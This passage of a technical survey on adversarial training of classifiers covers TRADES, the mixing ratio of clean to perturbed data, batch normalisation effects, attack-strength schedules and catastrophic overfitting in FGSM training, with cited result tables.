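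Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method called TRADES, which replaces the ratio with a continuous penalty weight. They started from the fact that an attack can succeed in two situations: the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the image correctly but a class boundary lies within ε. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

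$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

f_θ(x) is the network's output for image x, and β is the penalty weight (1/λ in the paper). The first term compares the output for the clean image with the label, and the second compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on both versions of a two-class image, a mixed loss still pushes the perturbed output towards the label, but the TRADES penalty doesn't, because the outputs already agree. The attack must maximise the disagreement between the outputs instead of the usual loss. The gradient of this disagreement is zero at the clean image, so the attack starts from a tiny random change.

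With β near zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training. A very large β favours a network that gives the same output for every input, because perturbing the input then never changes the output. Training only on perturbed data, in contrast, still uses the labels. The next table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results. They tested the CIFAR-10 models with PGD-20 at ε = 0.031 and the MNIST models with PGD-40 at ε = 0.1.

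| Penalty weight β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing β in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that TRADES is not very sensitive to β and recommended values between 1 and 10, but accuracy still varies considerably within that range. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, increasing β from 1 to 6 raised PGD-20 accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to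 84.92%.

A CIFAR-10 network trained with the mixed loss of Kurakin and colleagues had 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% accuracy under PGD-20, while the perturbed-only network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% and 47.04%. The choice between mixed and perturbed-only training seemed to make little difference to accuracy under PGD-20.

### The ratio on ImageNet under a 2,000-step attack

Xie and Yuille (2019) found a much larger effect in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with ε = 16 pixel levels, using PGD-30 with a step size of 1 as the training attack. They tested with PGD-2000, which has far more steps than most papers use. Both attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to make the network choose a specific wrong class, picked at random for each image.

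Xie and Yuille kept all the perturbed images in every batch and removed some of the clean ones. Their label "100% adv + 100% clean" therefore means one clean image for each perturbed image, a mixing ratio of 0.5. The table converts their labels into ratios.

| Clean images kept | Mixing ratio | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
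| 80% | 0.56 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 0.71 | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

Perturbed-only training beat equal mixing by 18.3 points under PGD-2000, but it produced the worst of the six networks under PGD-10. A researcher who tuned the ratio with PGD-10 would have chosen 0.56 and ended up with about half the available robustness. The accuracy of the mixed networks kept falling as the test attack took more steps, which fits gradient masking. Only the perturbed-only network levelled off, losing 0.4 points between 500 and 2,000 steps.

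The improvement wasn't steady either. PGD-2000 accuracy dropped to 15.3% at a ratio of 0.63 and almost doubled by 0.71. The jump could be a threshold like the one in the theoretical two-classifier example, but it could also be chance, since there is only one figure for each ratio.

These scores are not comparable with AutoAttack scores. A targeted attack has to make the network predict one particular class out of 1,000, while AutoAttack counts any wrong class as a success. An image that resists a targeted attack may still be easy to push into another class, so a targeted score of 39.2% doesn't directly indicate how the network would do on a leaderboard based on AutoAttack.

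### Pooled means and variances

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation for the difficulty of training on both clean and perturbed images. They proposed that the two kinds of image come from different distributions, and that one set of normalisation statistics cannot describe both.

In this invented example, clean images give one channel of the network values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and perturbed images give it values with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the pooled mean is 1. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances, 2.5, plus the variance between the two means, 1, which gives 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.87. Batch normalisation subtracts the pooled mean and divides by the pooled standard deviation. The table shows the result for several ratios of clean to perturbed images.

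| Statistics used | Clean images: mean, standard deviation | Perturbed images: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each kind | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Pooled, ratio 0.5 | −0.53, 0.53 | 0.53, 1.07 |
| Pooled, ratio 0.8 | −0.80, 0.50 | 0.20, 1.00 |
| Pooled, ratio 1.0 | −1.00, 0.50 | 0, 1 |

With pooled statistics, later layers receive clean and perturbed images at different positions and scales, which change with the ratio. At a ratio of 1.0, the statistics suit the perturbed images, and only clean test images are off-centre. One of Xie and Yuille's experiments is consistent with this. When they retrained only the batch normalisation layers of the perturbed-only network on clean images, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. A network trained on clean images still had 0% accuracy under PGD-2000 after they retrained its normalisation layers on perturbed images.

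The main test gave clean and perturbed images separate batch normalisation layers while sharing the rest of the network. The idea came from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which used an extra set of these layers to raise accuracy on ordinary images. With separate layers, training on an equal mix reached 38.3% accuracy under PGD-2000, almost as high as training on perturbed images alone. Adversarial logit pairing, a loss term whose published results other researchers disputed, raised the accuracy of mixed training only to 23.0%.

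However, separate layers did not combine high clean accuracy with robustness, because the user must choose one set of layers at test time without knowing whether an image has been attacked. The set for perturbed images gave 64.4% clean accuracy, far below the 78.0% of the network with pooled statistics. The set for clean images gave about 79% but offers hardly any protection against attacks. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids the choice by using the clean set only during training.

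### Why the ratio depends on the number of attack steps

Xie and Yuille repeated the comparison with weaker training attacks. The table gives accuracy under targeted PGD-2000.

| Training attack | Perturbed only (ratio 1.0) | Mixed (ratio 0.5), pooled statistics | Mixed (ratio 0.5), separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| PGD-20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| PGD-10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
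| PGD-5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 reduced robustness by 3.3 points when training used only perturbed data, and eliminated it when training mixed clean and perturbed data. The shorter attacks used larger steps, so they could still reach the edge of the perturbation budget from the clean image. The loss of robustness therefore wasn't caused by attacks that were too short to reach that edge.

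Changing the ratio of clean to perturbed data made a difference of 18 points with PGD-30 and 36 points with PGD-5. The number of attack steps had almost no effect at one ratio and a large effect at the other. This is a strong reason to search over the ratio and the attack settings jointly. Evaluating with PGD-10 would again have been misleading, because the mixed network trained with PGD-10 scored 56.6% under that attack, more than the perturbed-only network trained the same way, but 3.2% under PGD-2000.

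### Statistics or learned parameters?

Xie and Yuille reported exceptions. With ε = 8 instead of 16, networks trained on both clean and perturbed images with ordinary batch normalisation withstood strong attacks on ImageNet. They also cited earlier work with the same result on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggested that clean and perturbed images differ less in these cases.

A later study casts doubt on the exception for CIFAR-10. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 with equal weights on clean and perturbed data, using a PGD-10 attack with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 49.75% under PGD-10 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. The mixed training that appeared harmless on CIFAR-10 in the TRADES comparison may have had the same weakness, since only PGD-20 results were reported for it.

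The same study also tested why separate batch normalisation layers help. After normalising, a batch normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Using separate layers for clean and perturbed images therefore separates both the statistics and these learned parameters. Xie and Yuille had changed both at once, so Zhang and colleagues changed them one at a time. The rows with separate components use the version for perturbed images at test time.

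| Batch normalisation | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Everything separate | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 31.67% | 23.14% |
| Only scale and shift separate | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 30.89% | 23.43% |
| Only statistics separate | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 21.92% | 10.64% |

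With the smaller perturbation budget, using either separate statistics or a separate scale and shift for clean and perturbed data restored most of the robustness. With the larger budget, a separate scale and shift restored all of it, even with pooled statistics, while separate statistics alone restored less than half.

Another experiment swapped the statistics in the layers, using those of clean images for perturbed images and vice versa. AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 16/255 barely changed, at 22.40% with the swapped statistics and 22.51% with the matching ones. It should have fallen sharply if each kind of image needed its own statistics.

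Zhang and colleagues also questioned the evidence that clean and perturbed images have very different statistics. Xie and Yuille had compared statistics from layers with different scales and shifts. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scale and shift for both kinds of image, most of the gap disappeared, and the rest was about as large as the gap produced by random noise of the same size.

Their alternative explanation is that mixed training trains the network on two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and that each task needs some parameters of its own. This fits the CIFAR-10 results better than pooled statistics do. The arithmetic in the numerical example above is still correct, but it seems that a network can often learn to tolerate the distortion it describes. None of these studies repeated the separation on ImageNet with ResNet-152, where the original effect appeared.

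### Networks without batch normalisation

If batch normalisation caused the whole problem, the ratio should matter much less without it. Xie and Yuille replaced it with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. Equal mixing then reached 39.0% accuracy under PGD-2000, about the same as perturbed-only training with batch normalisation, and 67.5% accuracy on clean images, 5 points higher. This result is their best evidence that the batch matters. It doesn't fit easily with the two-task explanation, because group normalisation doesn't give the network a second set of parameters.

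Wang and colleagues removed all normalisation layers. On ImageNet with ε = 8, their ResNet-50 variant reached 74.06% clean accuracy and 23.56% under PGD-20, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for adversarial training with batch normalisation. The new network also rescales its weights, so the missing layers may not explain the whole gain. Unlike Xie and Yuille, they found that instance normalisation, a per-image method, helped only a little. The two results come from different networks, budgets and normalisation methods, and no experiment has settled the disagreement.

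Results from a text model suggest that batch normalisation does not explain every effect of the ratio of clean to perturbed data. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports tests of five ratios on ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters and no batch normalisation. The perturbed data came from AddSent, a set of reading questions in which the passage contains an added misleading sentence. Training with 10% perturbed data raised the share of exactly correct answers on AddSent by 10.79 points, and training with 20% raised it by 12.58 points, to 66.57%. Beyond 20%, that share fell sharply, and accuracy on the ordinary questions also declined.

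The model has no batch normalisation, so pooled batch statistics cannot be the cause. The paper hypothesises that the model is too small to learn both kinds of question. The experiment also differs importantly from PGD training because AddSent is a fixed collection that does not adapt to the model as it learns. The result shows that a ratio can be too high even without batch normalisation, but it doesn't justify using 20% for images.

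Network size may matter for images too. Sengphanith, Marez and Parameswaran (2024), in *Practical considerations for adversarial training*, set out to test whether the best ratio varies with model complexity, using ResNets of different sizes on CIFAR-10. A more recent experiment points in that direction. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that draws a perturbation level at random during training, with zero as one of the levels. Doubling the sampling weight of clean images had opposite effects on two CIFAR-10 networks:

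| Network | Sampling weight of clean images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.08% | 43.45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.77% | 44.85% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.56% | 46.63% |

More clean data made the smaller network slightly more robust and the larger one slightly less. The differences are under two points, so repeated runs would have to confirm them.

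*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) runs the PGD attack only on selected images in each batch, which saves computation, and includes a separately weighted loss term for all the clean images. This makes the ratio of clean to perturbed data harder to define, because the share of perturbed images and the weight of clean data are separate settings, as they were for Kurakin and colleagues in 2016.

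### Too many adversarial examples in malware detection

Malware researchers have warned that training a network on too many adversarial examples can make it more vulnerable. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, repeat this warning, saying that adding more than 100 did so. The original experiment, in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* by Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), had more mixed results.

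Grosse and colleagues trained small networks to detect malicious Android apps from lists of features that an app has or lacks. Their attack added harmless features until the network classified a malicious app as safe. They made 20, 100 or 250 such examples, mixed them with safe apps and trained each of three networks on the mixture for one more epoch. The networks' original training batches had contained 30%, 40% or 50% malware.

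For the 30% network, 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%. With 250 examples, the rate rose to as much as 79% for both the 30% and 40% networks. For the 50% network, smaller numbers of examples had almost no effect, and only 250 lowered the rate, from 69% to 68%.

The warning holds for two of the three networks, and the experiment did not really vary the mixing ratio. Grosse and colleagues always combined the adversarial examples with safe apps in the network's original proportion. The 30% network's extra training data contained 30% adversarial examples whether there were 20 of them or 250, so only the amount of data changed. The researchers also made the examples once, against the old network, and did not update them as the weights changed.

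Podschwadt and Takabi used a multi-step attack to regenerate the adversarial examples during training. On a small set of 398 apps, the success rate of Grosse and colleagues' attack fell from 100% to 27.5%. An attack that removed suspicious features instead of adding harmless ones still succeeded every time.

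## Experiments on attack strength and how it changes during training

In the ImageNet experiments on mixing, the number of attack steps hardly mattered when every training image was perturbed. This section covers how the budget ε, the step size and the number of steps combine to determine attack strength, and whether training should begin with a weaker attack than it ends with. Most of the experiments train only on perturbed images.

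### How far an attack can reach

With a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, two steps from the clean image can move a pixel by at most 4/255, half the budget. Ten steps are enough to reach the limit and then change direction. For example, a pixel can reach +8/255 after four steps, and if the gradient then reverses, the other six can bring it to −4/255.

A random start changes the calculation because a pixel may begin at the edge of its allowed range opposite the one the gradient points towards. The table gives the highest value a pixel can reach, in units of 1/255, when the gradient always points upwards.

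| Steps | Step size | Starting at the clean value, 0 | Starting at −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

An attack can reach the perturbation limit ε from any allowed starting point only if the number of steps n times the step size α is at least 2ε. An attack from the clean image needs only ε. Mądry and colleagues used an nα of 1.75ε for CIFAR-10 and 1.33ε for MNIST. More steps don't guarantee a stronger attack, because the steps may also be smaller. From the clean image, ten steps of 0.8/255 can move a pixel no further than four steps of 2/255, which is 8/255 in total. If the gradient changes sign for one of the ten steps, the pixel moves only 6.4/255.

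*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) sets the step size to a quarter of the budget ε, so its 20 steps add up to a distance of 5ε at both training budgets.

Robustness doesn't depend only on how far the training attack can move an input. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 attack steps and varied the step size from ε down to ε/8. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust networks and steps of ε/8 the least robust, although 20 steps of ε/8 can cross the whole allowed range. With a step size of ε/6, going from 10 to 40 steps made little or no difference.

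### What more steps buy

Extra attack steps soon stop helping because the loss is already near the highest value the attack can reach. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses were close together even though the perturbations were far apart. They also saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

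Training with too few attack steps does more harm. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports training a wide CIFAR-10 network with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and measuring how far the loss departs from a linear approximation within the perturbation budget. The departure was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and about 0.1 with four or more. Short attacks easily overshoot when the loss is as curved as it was with one or two steps.

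Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used ten attack steps in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They warned that fewer than seven often lead to masked gradients unless the trainer takes special care, and they found no significant improvement from using more than ten. Training the same network ten times gave a robust accuracy of 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points under a set of strong attacks. An improvement of a few tenths of a point from extra steps could therefore easily be due to chance, and going from 10 to 20 steps almost doubles the computation needed for training.

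### When the attack is too strong for the network

Mądry and colleagues tested how large a network must be to learn from a strong attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, they began with a tiny network (two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, then 64 hidden units) and kept doubling its size. Under PGD training, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, but larger ones learned, and their loss on adversarial examples fell as they grew.

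A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every image has a cross-entropy of 2.30 under any attack. A network too small to get its worst-case loss below 2.30 gains nothing by using the image, so this constant answer is a reasonable solution for it.

Size may not be the only cause. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a large network, on house numbers with ten attack steps and a budget of 12/255. Its accuracy was 19.59%, exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so it probably predicted "1" every time. They suggested that ResNet-50 might be too small. It may instead have been able to represent a better solution but failed to reach it because the attack was at full strength from the first update, a problem that an attack schedule is meant to prevent.

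### Four rules for starting weak

Cai and colleagues measured attack strength by the number of steps k, with a step size of ε/k. Training proceeds in lessons. Lesson 0 uses clean images, and lesson l uses PGD-l. After each epoch, the program calculates the share of validation images V that survive every attack so far:

$$A_l = \frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in V : f_\theta(\mathrm{PGD}_i(x)) = y \ \text{for all } i = 0,\dots,l\}\big|}{|V|}$$

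When this share has not risen for ten epochs, the program restores the best weights and starts the next lesson. The last lesson is number 7 on CIFAR-10 and number 10 on house numbers.

Wang and colleagues objected that more steps don't reliably make a stronger example, and replaced the step count with a measure of how nearly the attack has converged. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the altered image and δ the change made so far. Their criterion is

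$$c = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle$$

The first term is the most that any allowed change could gain if the loss were linear with slope g, and the second is what δ gains. Take two pixels with a gradient of (3, −1) and a budget of 8. The most any change can gain is 32. A δ of (8, −8) gains all of it, so c is 0, while a δ of (8, 8) gains 16 and leaves c at 16. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image as soon as c falls to

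$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\ 0\Big)$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments use a c_max of 0.5 and a T′ of 100 out of 120 epochs, so the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs. One weakness of the criterion is that c is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so an attack on a network with masked gradients would seem to have converged perfectly.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes friendly adversarial training, which varies attack length without a preset schedule. PGD runs for up to K steps but stops τ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. With K = 10 and τ = 1, an image that the network gets wrong after step 3 receives one more step, and an image that it keeps getting right receives all ten. Early in training, the network misclassifies most images after a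 few steps, so the attacks are short. They lengthen as the network becomes more robust. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD training.

The simplest schedule raises the budget in a straight line over the first T epochs:

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_{\max}\cdot \min(t/T,\ 1)$$

With T = 10 and a final budget of 8/255, the budget is 0.8/255 at epoch 1 and 4/255 at epoch 5. A step size of 2/255 is too large at epoch 1, because it overshoots the budget from any starting point and PGD can only jump between the two edges of the allowed range.

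### Why starting weak might help

Zhang and colleagues argued that a full-length attack moves many images far across the class boundary and in among images of the other class, so the network has to fit examples with different labels in the same place. They called this cross-over mixture and illustrated it with a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In one of its later layers, the outputs for the two classes overlapped heavily under the full 20-step attack (PGD-20) but much less when the attack stopped at the first misclassification.

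By the same argument, ordinary PGD training should break down at large budgets, and it did. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy tested at 8/255 rose slightly as the training budget increased, then dropped sharply beyond a training budget of about 0.06 (15/255). Friendly training tolerated larger budgets, although with τ = 3 its robust accuracy also declined above 0.09.

Wang and colleagues tested timing more directly by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and then continuing with PGD as usual. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and PGD also converged better late in training. They suggested that very hard examples at the start may keep a network from learning useful features.

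Their convergence proof shows why the attack must still be strong at the end of training. It bounds the average squared gradient of the adversarial loss by the sum of two terms. One shrinks as training gets longer, while the other doesn't shrink with training length and is proportional to the largest c that the attack leaves. The proof assumes that the loss curves downwards everywhere within the budget, so that each image has a single worst change, but real networks don't satisfy this assumption.

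### Weak attacks flatter the model

The objection to weak training attacks is that a network can learn to defeat them without becoming robust, and that a similar test attack will not reveal this. Cai and colleagues' results include an extreme case. Their full test included PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and adversarial examples made on other networks. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

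| Training | Accuracy under PGD with up to 7 steps | Accuracy under the full test |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 throughout | 45.78% | 45.39% |
| Curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% |
| Curriculum with mixed batches | 73.36% | 2.85% |

The curriculum improved robustness to the attacks used in training by more than 20 points, but it did worse than ordinary PGD training under the full test. Mixed batches, which contain examples from all the lessons so far, further improved robustness to the training attacks but reduced robustness under the full test almost to zero.

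Cai and colleagues introduced mixed batches because networks forgot earlier lessons. On house numbers, accuracy against PGD-6 was almost 100% after lesson 7 but below 10% during lesson 9. A network that resists nine small steps but fails against six larger ones has not learned to resist every change within the budget. The attack's design may have encouraged this, because it starts at the clean image and takes k steps of ε/k. Each pixel change can therefore have only about k + 1 values, which differ from lesson to lesson. A network could learn to recognise such patterns, much as it does in label leaking.

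The complete method also rounds every pixel to 4 bits before classification, which raised the full-test figure to 65.93%, and to 69.27% with another network. These figures may overstate robustness, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can mislead gradient attacks. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues set a record of 65.88% under stronger tests, using much larger networks and extra data.

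Later comparisons show a milder version of the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tested the curriculum and their own schedule on a wide CIFAR-10 network, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with friendly training. The attack in the C&W column takes PGD steps on Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares class scores directly instead of using cross-entropy.

| Training, ε = 8/255 | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
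|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 at constant strength | 87.30% | 56.10% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Convergence schedule | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, early-stopped attack | 89.34% | 65.52% | 46.13% | 46.82% |

The convergence schedule's gain fell from 7.4 points under FGSM to 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under C&W. Friendly training's gain fell from 9.4 points under FGSM to 0.3 under PGD-20 and zero under C&W. The curriculum lost 4.5 points under C&W. The first row is also a weak baseline, because its figures come from the original 2017 paper and nobody retrained that network with the newer recipes.

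In this table, friendly training still gains 2 points of clean accuracy without losing robustness. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model can become robust without losing clean accuracy. They had found that raising τ beyond 2 kept lowering clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed level, but that experiment used only FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks, shortly before AutoAttack appeared.

### The re-test with AutoAttack

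Pang and colleagues re-tested friendly training and a gradual increase in ε on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, keeping the rest of the recipe the same. For friendly training, they increased τ by one twice during the run.

| Attack schedule | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
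| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |
| ε rising over 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% |
| ε rising over 15 epochs | 82.75% | 53.27% | 48.17% |
| ε rising over 20 epochs | 82.78% | 53.62% | 48.48% |

Stopping the attack early, as friendly training does, raises clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points but lowers robustness under AutoAttack by 1.9 to 2.6 points. That loss is around ten times the spread that Gowal and colleagues measured between repeated runs, though they used a different network. Friendly training therefore trades some robustness for clean accuracy, as a smaller penalty weight does in TRADES. Testing only with PGD-10 would miss more than half of the loss, because robustness under PGD-10 falls by less than 1 point.

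Raising ε gradually changes accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points, which may well be noise. Pang and colleagues concluded that warm-up is unnecessary in this setting. Their result covers residual networks that train without trouble at a budget of 8/255, so warm-up had little to improve. Later work reports gains from warm-up in vision transformers. Pang and colleagues also didn't re-test the curriculum or the convergence schedule, so the evidence on those two still comes mostly from PGD and C&W attacks.

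### Schedules from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent case for raising ε gradually at the start of training comes from fine-tuning, which continues training a network already trained on other data. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adapted six non-robust networks to five small image datasets. With PGD-style training at a constant ε, some networks learned almost nothing for many epochs. In one set of runs at ε = 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on general objects, around epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft types. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

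Their schedule keeps ε at zero until epoch T₁ and then raises it to the target ε_g by epoch T₂:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon_g & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

The runs lasted 50 epochs, with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. For Swin, a vision transformer, trained to classify aircraft types at ε = 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 7.7% to 73.8%, and accuracy under ten steps of APGD (the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack) rose from 4.8% to 32.0%. The slope of the increase in ε matters most. Jumping straight from zero to the full budget usually destroyed what the network had learned. Drawing ε at random in each epoch often failed because large budgets came too early.

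An automatic version of the schedule raises ε steadily from the point where clean validation accuracy stops improving until the last epoch. A Swin model trained this way to classify aircraft types reached 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy, slightly below the results with the hand-set schedule but far above those with constant ε.

The benefit of the schedule depends on whether constant-strength training fails. When Ngnawé and colleagues started from a Swin network that had already been adversarially trained, constant ε worked well for classifying aircraft types. The schedule lowered robust accuracy from 56.5% to 49.9% while raising clean accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2%. This fits the small effect that Pang and colleagues saw in networks that already trained without difficulty.

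Ngnawé and colleagues favour "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to ε_g, which gives weight to clean accuracy and to weak attacks. For a ConvNeXt network on dog breeds at 4/255, the schedule raised expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2% but cut accuracy at the full budget from 31.6% to 26.3%. Whether the schedule helped therefore depends on which attacks the user expects. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* found a similar problem when ε was drawn uniformly at random during training. This gave 71.23% accuracy averaged over several test budgets, against 69.79% for a constant 8/255, but neither method did consistently well at budgets that differed from its training.

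Other recent methods adapt the attack to something more specific than the epoch:

- *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives each image its own budget between 4/255 and 12/255, according to how its confidence ranks among the others.
- *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) uses a cheaper approximation of PGD with a threshold setting. A constant threshold made training very sensitive to its value, and letting it decay to zero was more stable.
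- *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) raises the budget linearly for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Without the rise, training became erratic and both clean and robust accuracy fell. The rise also phases in an extra penalty term, so the result isn't a clean test of ε alone.

Papers still differ in the attacks they use for testing. *Ignition Phase* (2025), which puts ordinary training before adversarial training, includes AutoAttack among its tests. *SORA* (2026), a one-step method with an adaptive step size, uses PGD-10 to compare training budgets. Ngnawé and colleagues used ten-step APGD for their main results and AutoAttack for some additional results with Swin. An error of about 2 points, the size Pang and colleagues found, could not account for a gain of 27 points on aircraft types, but it could easily reverse the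 result for ResNet-50 on bird species at 4/255, where the schedule led by 0.24 points at the full budget.

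## Why training with one-step attacks can suddenly collapse

FGSM requires the least computation of the common training attacks, but training with it can cause catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues described and named in 2020. Partway through a run that seems to be going well, robustness to multi-step attacks disappears, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM goes up.

### The random start only postponed the collapse

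Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective. Wong and colleagues made it work by starting the attack at a random point η within the budget instead of at the clean image:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big)\Big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The FGSM runs lasted 30 epochs and the PGD-7 run lasted 40. The test attack took 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts.

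| Training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 2/255 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They suspected that the collapse came from too little variety in the training examples. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly +8 or −8, so a network could learn to resist those two values and nothing in between. A random start produces intermediate values, but a step of 16 removes them, because even a pixel that starts at −8 ends at +8. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes did tend to lie between zero and the limit of 8.

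The random start only delayed the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, so a 30-epoch run would have missed it. A larger budget also brings the collapse back. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that the random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

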